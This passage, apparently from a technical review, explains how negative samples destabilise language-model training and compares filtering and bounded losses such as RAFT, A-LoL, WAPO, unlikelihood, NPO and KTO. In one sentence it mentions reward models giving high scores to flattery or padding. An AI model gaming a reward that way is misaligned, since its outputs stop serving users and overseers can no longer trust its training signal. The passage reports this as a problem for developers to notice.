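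In unlearning with only negative samples, the negative updates pushed the model towards its eventual answers throughout training. In DPO, the negative part of the loss had no clear effect of this kind on prompts that resembled the training data. On prompts from another dataset, it first pushed the model away from its eventual answers and only later towards them. In on-policy runs, including GRPO, it mostly offset the positive part. The three-token calculation therefore reliably predicts the effect of one update, or of many purely negative ones in a row, but training on a mixed loss can lead to a different result.

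### Which negative samples cause the collapse

Huo and colleagues tested whether collapse comes from all bad samples or only from those that training has already made unlikely. They built a synthetic task in which a small network with a Gaussian policy chooses a point in a plane. Each of 4,096 training situations had four good actions and eight bad ones. The bad actions in a situation all had the same reward, and so the same advantage, but lay at different distances from the policy's centre. An action counted as far if it was more than five standard deviations away, and the researchers re-sorted the actions as the policy moved.

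Performance collapsed when training included all the negative updates. The experimenters then repeated the training with the same data and starting point, changing only the negative updates.

| Change to the negative updates | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Remove the near ones | Collapse largely unchanged |
| Remove the far ones | No collapse, and the reward recovers |
| Cap the far ones at the typical size of the near ones | No collapse, and the reward recovers |
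| Shrink all of them by the same factor | The run recovers |
| Remove the far ones and strengthen the near ones to match | Partial recovery |

The first two rows show that the far updates caused the collapse in this task. The fourth row suggests that their size was the main reason, because weakening all the updates also prevented it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because near updates with the same total strength did less damage than the far ones, as the last row shows.

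These results carry over to language models only in part, because the gradient of a Gaussian policy grows with distance, while that of a softmax levels off. Huo and colleagues also measured gradients in a half-billion-parameter language model, using wrong answers to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The gradients remained substantial for the answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Very unlikely bad samples therefore still affect a language model, but there is no sign that their effect keeps growing as it does for the Gaussian policy.

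A second experiment varied ρ, the strength of all negative updates relative to the positive ones. In the task, the best action lay beyond the centre of the good examples, and a bad action lay on the opposite side. A policy that only imitated the good examples would therefore settle near their centre, where the task's reward formula gives about 0.65, compared with 1 for the best action.

As ρ increased from zero, the reward in new situations rose above the level that positive samples alone could reach. Beyond a certain value of ρ, the policy kept moving in the same direction and overshot the best action, so the reward fell, and at the highest values performance collapsed.

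Some repulsion can therefore teach a model something that the good samples don't contain. But the task was designed so that moving away from the bad action always meant moving towards the best one. Moving away from a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may not lead towards a correct one, since most of the alternatives are also wrong.

### How the damage reaches grammar and format

A negative weight on a wrong solution also makes its correct spelling, sensible sentences and expected closing phrase less likely. Training on good responses makes these same features more likely. If each logit could change independently, the larger total weight would determine the net effect, but shared parameters can reverse it.

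Suppose the word that introduces a final answer has a probability of 99 percent after the working in a good solution and 50 percent after the working in a bad one. The good solution has a weight of +1 and the bad one a weight of −0.5. The gradient for the word's logit is the weight times one minus the word's probability, so the good solution pushes the logit up by 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 and the bad one pushes it down by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The downward push is 25 times as strong despite having half the weight, because the word's probability in the good solution is already close to 1.

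The two contexts use the same network, so part of the change in one carries over to the other. If more than 4 percent carries over, the word becomes less likely even in the good solution. Suppose the share stays fixed at 80 percent and the word has only one alternative. As training continues, the word's probability after the bad working approaches zero. After the good working, it falls from 99 percent to about 60 percent, where the upward push of 0.4 from the good solution balances the downward push of 0.4 carried over from the bad one. The model then omits a required word in four out of ten good solutions, even though the good samples outweighed the bad ones by two to one.

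Real networks are more complicated, but Ren and Sutherland measured this kind of spillover in them. In their analysis, training on one example affects another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients, which measures how similar the two are to the network. During DPO, paraphrases of rejected responses fell in probability faster than paraphrases of preferred responses did, although neither kind appeared in the training data.

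This mechanism could also explain why Le Roux and colleagues' model stopped writing the phrase that introduces its final answer, though they did not test this explanation directly. Huo and colleagues found similar damage to format when they trained the half-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of Countdown solutions, with one right expression and 9 to 16 wrong ones per puzzle. After DPO, 66 percent of the model's answers were valid arithmetic expressions that used the given numbers, compared with about 99 percent for three methods that removed the negative updates or weakened them for unlikely responses. The DPO model had the advantage of a short round of fine-tuning on right answers, after which it solved 10 to 14 percent of new puzzles within eight attempts. By the end of training, it solved 8.5 percent.

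### Warning signs in a training run

A loss that keeps falling below zero is the easiest sign to see. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, describe the problem in systems that generate responses with an older copy of the model. Suppose a group contains two right answers with weights of +0.5 and two wrong ones with weights of −0.5. If all four have an average surprisal of 0.5 per token, the terms cancel and the loss is zero. If later updates lower the surprisal of the right answers to 0.4 and raise that of the wrong ones to 3, the average loss becomes −0.65, almost all of it from the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues observed this imbalance in their own training runs and link it to instability. The loss exaggerates the imbalance in the updates, because surprisal can rise without limit but the push on each logit can't. Recording the positive and negative parts of the loss separately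 shows which samples are making it fall.

A decline in the likelihood of good responses is more informative, since training is supposed to raise it. The gap in likelihood between good and bad responses can hide this decline. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the gap widened throughout, even while the preferred responses were becoming less likely. Developers can catch the problem by tracking the log-likelihood of a fixed set of good responses and of the model's own top tokens. If the first falls while the second rises, training is probably shifting probability to tokens that were already the most likely.

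The size of the gradient should shrink or level off as a model learns its data. With negative samples it can rise, because tokens that were once nearly certain become unlikely, and the gradient from each grows from almost zero to nearly its maximum. Many training programs cap the overall size of the gradient, which limits the size of each step but doesn't change its direction. The gradient size before the cap is the one to monitor, since the cap can hide the rise.

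The most direct evidence of damage is invalid output, such as missing answer phrases, expressions that a program can't read, and repeated text. Huo and colleagues report the share of valid expressions separately from the share of correct answers, because a drop in accuracy could result from either bad reasoning or unreadable answers. They also record numerical errors and vanishing probabilities as separate events, since a model can still receive high rewards while its range of outputs shrinks.

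## Removing the samples with negative weight

The surest way to prevent this damage is to set every negative weight to zero and train only on the remaining responses. Developers often call this rejection sampling. The idea predates its use on language models. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) cites 2018 work that trained agents only on their good actions.

### What the model learns from filtered data

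Once the samples with negative weight are removed, the loss has the lower bound proved earlier. It equals a constant times the cross-entropy −Σ t(y) log π(y), where t is the data distribution reweighted by the remaining positive weights. This cross-entropy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for data drawn from t.

In the earlier three-response example, the third response still loses probability to the good ones after its negative weight is removed. With free logits, its logit changes by −0.44π(y) at each step, compared with −0.06 − 0.38π(y) when the negative weight is kept. As the response becomes rare, the first change shrinks toward zero, while the second stays above 0.06 in size.

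Lowering the baseline to the smallest reward also eliminates negative weights, but when rewards are graded, it produces a different model than removing the samples does, as in the example of the four answers to 12 × 15.

| Response | Reward | Weight, mean as baseline, negatives set to zero | Best probability | Weight, smallest reward as baseline | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct working and answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.9 | 56% |
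| B: correct answer, no working | 0.6 | 0.1 | 17% | 0.5 | 31% |
| C: sound method, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 13% |
| D: wrong number, no working | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the baseline keeps C in the data, so the best model answers wrongly one time in eight. With only two reward levels the difference disappears. If right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, a baseline of −1 gives them weights of 2 and 0, which is filtering with a doubled step size. (A more moderate shift of the baseline removes only part of the negative weight.)

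Filtering by reward can also keep different responses than filtering by advantage. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, keeps every response with a positive reward and uses a multiple of that reward as the weight. Correct answers that scored slightly below average would have become negative samples if it had used the batch mean as a baseline.

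### Why imitating good samples raises the expected reward

Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u, and taking u to be the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y) gives

J = Σ μ(y)r(y) · π(y)/μ(y) ≥ Σ μ(y)r(y) [1 + log(π(y)/μ(y))]

The right-hand side is a constant minus the filtered loss, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to explain why fine-tuning on filtered data works so well, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the proof. When the reward is negative, the inequality reverses, and the weighted loss gives only an upper bound on the expected reward, as Le Roux and colleagues note. Training can raise an upper bound forever without improving the model.

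The two sides of the bound are equal when the model matches the source of the data, and the gap between them grows as the model moves away from that source. If a good response becomes ten times as likely under the model as under the source, the ratio is 10 but the bound is only 3.3. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by adding importance weights to the fine-tuning loss. Developers can also close the gap by generating new data from the updated model and filtering again.

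When there are two reward levels, every sample in the filtered data is correct, so a model that matched the data exactly would already have the highest possible reward. Negative samples are therefore worth keeping only if data are limited or the model must handle prompts it has not seen.

### Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied filtering to a fixed collection of existing responses, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method at the time, needs fresh samples throughout training. The paper's method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), has five steps.

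1. Fine-tune a language model on the training data in the ordinary way and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Add a small network on top of the frozen model and train it to predict, from the prompt alone, the reward the model's own response would get. Baheti and colleagues trained it in about ten minutes, on one sampled response to each of 280 prompts.
3. Subtract the prediction from the reward of each training response to get its advantage.
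4. Discard the responses with negative advantages.
5. Train on the rest, weighting each response by its advantage and its importance ratio relative to the reference model. The method clips the ratio to between 0.1 and 1.9, and draws responses with high advantages more often.

The prediction gives each prompt its own baseline. If the model's own answers to a question average 0.5, a training response that scores 0.4 is removed, even if a person wrote or chose it. Doubling a response's advantage roughly quadruples its influence, because the advantage determines both how often the response appears and how much weight it gets.

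The main experiment used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which had 143,000 training conversations. In each one, people had marked the better of two assistant responses. Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 12 methods, three times each. A-LoL and the other reward-based methods used only the preferred responses, and A-LoL discarded about 46,000 of those, or a third. A separate reward model then scored the trained models on 8,200 test conversations.

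| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51 |
| Further fine-tuning on all preferred responses | 51.9 | 43 |
| Reward as weight, nothing discarded | 55.1 | 39 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 |

A-LoL came close to DPO without using the rejected responses, and its results varied less between runs. DPO's responses were much longer than the preferred responses in the test set, which had an average length of 47. When human judges compared the models' responses with the preferred ones on safety, a variant of A-LoL with a separate ratio for each token won 63 percent of comparisons and DPO won 54 percent, but each percentage comes from fewer than 50 comparisons.

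A-LoL's gain over weighting by reward comes from two changes, subtracting a baseline and discarding data. An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of discarding data. Baheti and colleagues sampled responses at random from the full dataset, keeping negative advantages in one run and setting them to zero in another. They report that removing the negative advantages helped, and that sampling high-advantage responses more often helped further. Clipping the importance ratios mattered more than either, since without it they fluctuated so much that the model degenerated completely.

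They also read the 50 responses with the lowest advantages. Of these, 26 were unsafe, 2 contained inappropriate opinions, and 22 were of poor quality. People had preferred all 50 to an alternative, so the filter found problems that the human labels didn't reflect. But A-LoL discards the unsafe responses instead of using them as examples of what an assistant should avoid.

Filtering was robust to noisy data in a second experiment. Baheti and colleagues trained one small chatbot on 88,000 highly upvoted Reddit replies and another on 87,000 highly downvoted ones. The sum of five quality scores rose from 2.93 to 3.28 with the upvoted data and from 2.87 to 3.18 with the downvoted data. A-LoL discarded 36 percent of the upvoted replies and 48 percent of the downvoted ones.

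### Training only on correct answers

Since then, much of the research has moved to problems with checkable answers, where the model generates its own training data. *RAFT* (2023) introduced the corresponding filter, reward-ranked fine-tuning. The method samples several responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with methods that also learn from wrong answers. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four responses per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They also tested RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping to RAFT. Their REINFORCE and GRPO runs used both techniques, so RAFT++ is a fairer comparison than RAFT. The scores below are average accuracies on three test sets.

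| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within one point of GRPO on both models and more than two points above REINFORCE. Training on wrong answers therefore added little under GRPO and seems to have hurt performance under REINFORCE.

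The training curves show a larger difference. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen much faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples keep the model exploring. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and its later results improved. So a developer can recover at least some of the lost exploration without negative samples.

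Removing the negative samples may not be the only cause of the fall in entropy. When all four answers to a problem are right, GRPO gives each a weight of zero, but RAFT++ still trains on all four, so it keeps sharpening the model on problems the model already solves.

Some developers now use both approaches in sequence. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, first fine-tunes over several rounds on verified successes only. Each round restarts from the same base model to avoid drift. *CUA-Master* then uses reinforcement learning to try to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches.

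### Prompts with only wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues then looked for the source of REINFORCE's weakness by removing different groups of prompts from the Llama model's training. Reward rose most when they removed prompts whose four answers were all wrong, while removing prompts whose answers were all right made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, their version that removes both kinds, scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, slightly above GRPO.

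The harm from all-wrong prompts fits the squeezing explanation. On these prompts, REINFORCE without a baseline lowers the probability of all four answers, and there is no correct answer whose probability it can raise instead.

GRPO automatically ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their result for subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This variant also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, yet it did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Removing these prompts clearly helped in their setting, but why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE remains uncertain.

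### Hard prompts and wasted samples

Filtering works only if at least one response is good. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, four attempts include a correct answer only 4 percent of the time. With 100 attempts this rises to 63 percent, but nearly all the computation goes into answers that the filter discards. The filtered data also over-represent easy problems, because those supply most of the correct answers.

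Developers have responded by spending more attempts where they are needed. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that gives every problem 2 attempts, then gives harder ones 10 and finally 100. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts the number of attempts per prompt during RAFT training and reports that the same scheduling also improves GRPO. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) reports that adaptive sampling produced gains of about 37 and 39 percentage points on its two hardest groups of training problems, which the base model had rarely or never solved. More attempts can't help if the model has no realistic chance of producing a correct answer.

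On hard prompts, filtering keeps most of GRPO's expected on-policy gradient. The two methods differ only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If a share q of the model's answers is right and the mean reward is the baseline, right answers have a weight of 1 − q and wrong ones −q. On-policy, the right answers contribute (1 − q)∇q to the expected gradient and the wrong ones q∇q. Both contributions point in the same direction, so removing the wrong answers makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction. When q is 10 percent, the right answers make up nine tenths of the total. This equivalence in direction fails with few samples or off-policy data, and the wrong answers can then carry information that the right ones lack.

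### Loss of variety

Training on correct answers tends to favour those the model already prefers. Suppose it gives one correct answer a probability of 30 percent, another 10 percent and the wrong answers 60 percent. The likelier correct answer appears in three times as many samples. One average on-policy step of size one on the correct samples changes the three logits by +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24, so the ratio between the correct answers grows from 3 to about 3.4. Repeated steps on fresh samples continue to widen it. (Training to convergence on a large filtered dataset would leave the ratio at 3.)

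In on-policy training, wrong answers don't prevent the model from concentrating on one correct answer, since they leave the direction of the expected update unchanged. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) showed this with GRPO on a toy problem with three correct tokens. Even when all three started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling grew until one token dominated.

Filtering does seem to speed up the narrowing in practice. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on positive samples alone made entropy drop rapidly and responses become shorter, while training on negative samples alone kept entropy higher. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only on right answers reduced diversity.

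### Learning what to avoid

A filtered dataset contains no mistakes, so the model trains only on situations that arise in successful answers. If a solution goes wrong in its third line, the model can learn to write a better third line from correct solutions that pass through the same point. But those solutions don't show how to continue after the error, so any bad habit that appears only there, such as inventing a result to reach a plausible answer, goes uncorrected. Le Roux and colleagues got lower accuracy from training on correct solutions alone than from training on correct and incorrect ones together, although their method also limited the influence of the incorrect ones.

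However, a single negative weight applies to the whole of a wrong answer, so it also penalises any sound steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is one reason wrong answers helped so little. The model's prior ability also matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that in subjects where the model was weak, training on right answers alone worked better than training on wrong answers alone.

Filtering also has practical advantages. *RAFT* separates generation from training, which reduces the memory needed. Developers can read the filtered responses before training on them, and may notice if the reward model has been giving high scores to flattery or padding.

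### Filtering inside GRPO

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces WAPO, which keeps GRPO's group baseline, importance ratios and clipping but sets every negative advantage to zero. Unlike RAFT++, WAPO gives a correct answer a weight of 1 − q, so its updates shrink as the model gets better at a prompt.

This result came from training a 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of token update at a time. Raising the probability of tokens that were already likely was stable but soon stopped helping. Lowering the probability of likely tokens, or raising that of unlikely ones, made the output increasingly random until the reward collapsed. Lowering the probability of unlikely tokens helped at first, then produced confident, repetitive text. When the model was trained on increases for both likely and unlikely tokens,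 the two effects offset each other, and training was stable.

YSS and colleagues compared WAPO with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, on four datasets with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. DAPO collapsed in six of the twelve settings and GRPO in one, while GSPO and WAPO did not collapse in any. On questions that required several searches, WAPO had the best score in five of six settings. With Qwen3-4B on the hardest dataset, it reached 37.4 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for GSPO. On mathematics, another method beat WAPO in every setting, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

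The answers remained more varied than the entropy results would suggest. WAPO also had the highest pass@k on the search questions, meaning the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This may be because WAPO gives easy prompts smaller weights, though YSS and colleagues didn't test that separately.

Training can still collapse in some ways when the loss is bounded. In the same study, RAFT++ drifted towards answers with almost no reasoning. It divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a 50-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 500-token answer. WAPO avoids this bias by dividing every response's loss by the same length.

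*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) filters failed attempts only partly. It keeps every token of a successful attempt but only a chosen fraction of the tokens in a failed one, selecting those where the model was least certain. With a fraction of 0.2, a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens contributes 200 negative updates, and the other 800 tokens, which are more routine, are not penalized. The selected tokens still have negative weights, so the method reduces the number of harmful updates without limiting how far each one can lower a token's probability.

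## Loss functions that stay bounded on bad samples

Bad samples can stay in the data without making the loss unbounded if their loss terms have a lower bound. For a response y with weight −1, bounded methods replace the term log π(y) with a function of it that also falls as the response becomes less likely, but levels off. By the chain rule, the gradient of this function is ∇log π(y), the gradient of the original term, multiplied by a factor. This factor is always 1 for the original term, but with a lower bound it must shrink towards zero as the response becomes less likely, because a loss that kept falling at a steady rate would eventually pass any bound.

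In the earlier three-response example, suppose the third response contributes −0.06 log(1 − π(y)) to the loss instead of 0.06 log π(y). This term is smallest when the response has probability zero, which also leaves the most probability for the two good responses. The best model is therefore the same as if training had discarded the third response, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The penalty only lowers the third logit faster, by 0.50π(y) at each step instead of 0.44π(y). A bounded penalty can achieve more than discarding bad responses when a prompt has no good ones, or when making one bad response less likely also improves the model's answers to other prompts.

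### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training gives a bad token with probability π the loss −log(1 − π), which cannot fall below 0. Its gradient is that of a plain negative update multiplied by π/(1 − π), which is 9 for a token with a probability of 90 percent, 1 at 50 percent and about 0.01 at 1 percent. A plain negative update pushes the token's logit down by 1 − π, so unlikelihood training pushes it down by π. The push is therefore strong while the token is likely and fades as it becomes unlikely.

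This prevents the lasting damage in the earlier example, where the push carried over from bad solutions held the probability of the word that introduces a final answer at about 60 percent in good solutions. With unlikelihood and the same numbers, that probability dips to about 96 percent and then recovers, because the push from bad solutions stops once the word has become unlikely in them.

The penalty works on individual tokens but not on whole responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. If the penalty were applied to the whole response, its factor would be equally small, so training would hardly change the response. When the penalty is applied to each token separately, the push on each token's logit is 0.9.

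Welleck and colleagues combined the penalty with ordinary likelihood training. In the first stage, at each position in a Wikipedia text, they raised the likelihood of the true next word and penalised the other words that had already appeared. In the second, they fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, about half of which penalised repeated sequences in the model's own continuations. When the model always chose its most probable next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44 percent to 28 percent after the first stage and 6 percent after the second. The model became slightly worse at predicting real text, but crowdworkers preferred its continuations to those of a model trained without the penalty in 82 percent of comparisons.

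### Tokens the model is sure of

The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on near-certain tokens, which a plain negative update hardly affects. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is catastrophic because the loss goes to infinity and the gradients explode as a token's probability π approaches 1, so the model unlearns basics such as punctuation.

Pei and colleagues are right about the loss but wrong about the gradient. When a token's probability π is 0.999999, the loss is 13.8 and its slope with respect to π is a million. But training adjusts π through the logits, and the probability of a near-certain token barely changes with its logit. The derivative of π with respect to the token's logit is π(1 − π). Multiplying this by the slope, 1/(1 − π), gives a gradient of π on the logit, which can't exceed 1. The derivation in their appendix confirms this.

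Their concern about punctuation is still partly valid, because a long response may contain hundreds of near-certain tokens, and unlikelihood gives each of them a push close to 1. Rounding can also cause a numerical error, because the 16-bit format common in training rounds a probability above about 0.998 to 1, and the loss then requires the logarithm of zero. Using higher precision for that step can avoid this.

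Pei and colleagues' method trains a model away from a careless version of itself. The model answers a mathematics problem, and a frozen copy computes the probability of each token in the answer twice, once from the problem alone and once with an added prompt that encourages a particular kind of carelessness. The gate G is the amount by which the careless prompt raises the token's probability, or zero if it doesn't. To stop the supposed explosion, they pass the unlikelihood loss through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the penalty

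G · σ(−log(1 − π)) = G/(2 − π)

For a fixed gate, this penalty stays between G/2 and G. Its gradient with respect to the logit is Gπ(1 − π)/(2 − π)², which never exceeds G/8. For a token with 99 percent probability, the gradient is about 0.01G instead of 0.99G.

However, the gate already protects such tokens. If the frozen copy gives a token 99 percent probability without the careless prompt, the prompt can add at most one percentage point, so G is at most 0.01. Ordinary unlikelihood with the same gate would also push the token's logit by no more than 0.01.

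The experiments don't settle whether the sigmoid helps. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion, but Pei and colleagues compared only loss values and gradients, not accuracy, with and without the sigmoid. Training collapsed when they removed the KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point. The 4-billion-parameter model drifted away, its distance from that point oscillated sharply, and the average gate value dropped after about 120 steps. The sigmoid was still in place, so a bounded penalty did not keep training stable by itself.

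It is also unclear what the gate detects. An irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked about as well as a tailored description of careless reasoning, so the benefit may not depend on detecting specific reasoning errors.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) sets the strength of the push by comparing the model with a reference model, π_ref. It starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred response, which leaves

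(2/β) log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β)

This loss is a softplus, log(1 + e^x), of the log-ratio between the trained and reference models. A softplus is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative, so the loss cannot fall below 0. Its gradient is scaled by 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β), which equals 1 at the start of training, when the two models are the same, and falls towards zero as the response becomes less likely.

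The positive constant β determines how soon the factor falls. When a response has become ten times less likely, the factor is 0.18 with β = 1 but still 0.89 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, it reaches 0.18 only when the response is ten billion times less likely. A 33-token response becomes that much less likely if the probability of each token halves. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any fixed ratio, and NPO becomes training with the plain negative term, which is usually called gradient ascent in unlearning.

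A floor slows the fall of the logit but doesn't stop it. Suppose a response is unlikely from the start, the step size is 0.1, and only that response's logit changes.

| Steps | Fall in the logit, plain negative term | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.3 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 | 53 |

Taking ten times as many steps moves the logit ten times as far with the plain term, but with NPO it eventually adds only a fixed amount, about 2.3/β. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two options. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes that there are no more examples to forget than input features, and that the examples'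 inputs hardly overlap. Inputs in a language model can overlap heavily, so the theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't guarantee that language model training will be stable.

### Unlearning fictitious authors

The main test of NPO used TOFU, an unlearning benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had trained only on the remaining authors.

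They measured "forget quality" with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two models match. A separate score, "model utility", measured what the model still knew about the other authors and the real world.

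With gradient ascent, forget quality on the 1 percent task peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped drastically. On the larger tasks it rose briefly, never passed 0.05, and then fell to almost zero. Stopping early could have caught the peak on the smallest task, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern. With NPO, forget quality rose to a plateau and stayed there.

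On the 5 percent task, only versions of NPO passed 0.05. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss (ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining authors) passed 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. The comparison used each method's best epoch, so gradient ascent's later collapse did not affect its result.

The retain loss contributed much of this success. On the 10 percent task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, but a weight of 5 reduced forget quality. The paper attributes the benefit to the retain loss preserving sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. For NPO with the retain loss, forget quality also exceeded 0.05 when forgetting 50 and 90 percent of the authors, with retain weights of 5 and 12.

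### Limits of the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of the NPO paper's four authors, reports that the reference model biases NPO and limits how well it unlearns. The formula shows one way this can happen. At the start of training, the factor is 1 for every response, whether the model has memorised it or barely learned it, so NPO initially weights them all equally, as gradient ascent does.

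Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses u, the response's average log-likelihood per token. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives its loss in a form equivalent to

(2/β) log(1 + exp(βu + γ))

The floor is again 0, and γ is an adjustable margin. The factor is 2σ(βu + γ) divided by the number of tokens. With β = 1 and γ = 0, 2σ(βu + γ) is 0.95 for a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 90 percent, and 0.18 at 10 percent. SimNPO therefore pushes less, from the first step, on responses to which the model assigns low probability.

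Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO outperformed NPO on TOFU and two other unlearning benchmarks. They also tested whether forgotten material returned when they retrained the model on a little of it. Models unlearned with NPO recovered the material more easily from the shortest examples than from random ones, while those unlearned with SimNPO resisted relearning in both cases. A model can therefore pass an unlearning test even when the knowledge is easy to restore.

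### KTO and saturation at both ends

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of their loss from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow. Let r be the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). KTO gives a bad response the loss

λσ(β(r − z₀))

The constant λ sets the weight of bad responses. The reference point z₀ estimates the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, and it is treated as fixed at each training step. The loss stays between 0 and λ. If s is the sigmoid in the formula, the factor is λβs(1 − s), which is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as r moves away from z₀ in either direction.

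NPO's factor also shrinks as a response becomes unlikely, but it grows towards 2 if the response becomes more likely than under the reference model. KTO's factor goes to zero in both directions, so a bad response that the model strongly favours has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against wrong labels. They acknowledge that hard but necessary examples may also have little effect, and suggest remedying this with a lower β and more passes over the data.

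To test the shape of the loss, they fine-tuned a chat model with different functions in place of the sigmoid. They measured its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Function applied to the log-ratio | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (before KTO training) | 46.3 | 39.0 |
| Sigmoid, as in KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 43.2 | 42.5 |
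| Identity, which has no floor | 6.1 | 42.0 |

When the loss had no lower bound, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed, while GSM8K accuracy stayed above its starting level. The logarithm of the sigmoid, which gives bad samples the same softplus shape as NPO, avoided the collapse but did worse than the sigmoid on both tests. Each change also altered the loss on good samples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of changing it on bad ones.

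KTO doesn't need pairs of responses, so it can use data in which most samples are bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the good responses from one dataset and gave the remaining good ones about 13 times the weight of the bad ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO.

### The bidirectional negative feedback loss

Mao and colleagues use a reference model token by token. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss gives a bad token the plain negative gradient while its probability is at or above its reference value. Below that value, the factor is

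[π/(1 − π)] · [(1 − π_ref)/π_ref]

This is the token's odds under the current model divided by its odds under the reference model. It equals unlikelihood's factor, rescaled to be 1 at the reference probability. The loss −((1 − π_ref)/π_ref) log(1 − π) has the same gradient and never falls below 0. Mao and colleagues implement it as a cross-entropy with a target distribution that they recompute at every step, and they divide by the response's length. Ignoring that division, the push on a bad token's logit compares with the alternatives as follows.

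| Reference probability | Current probability | Plain negative term | Unlikelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

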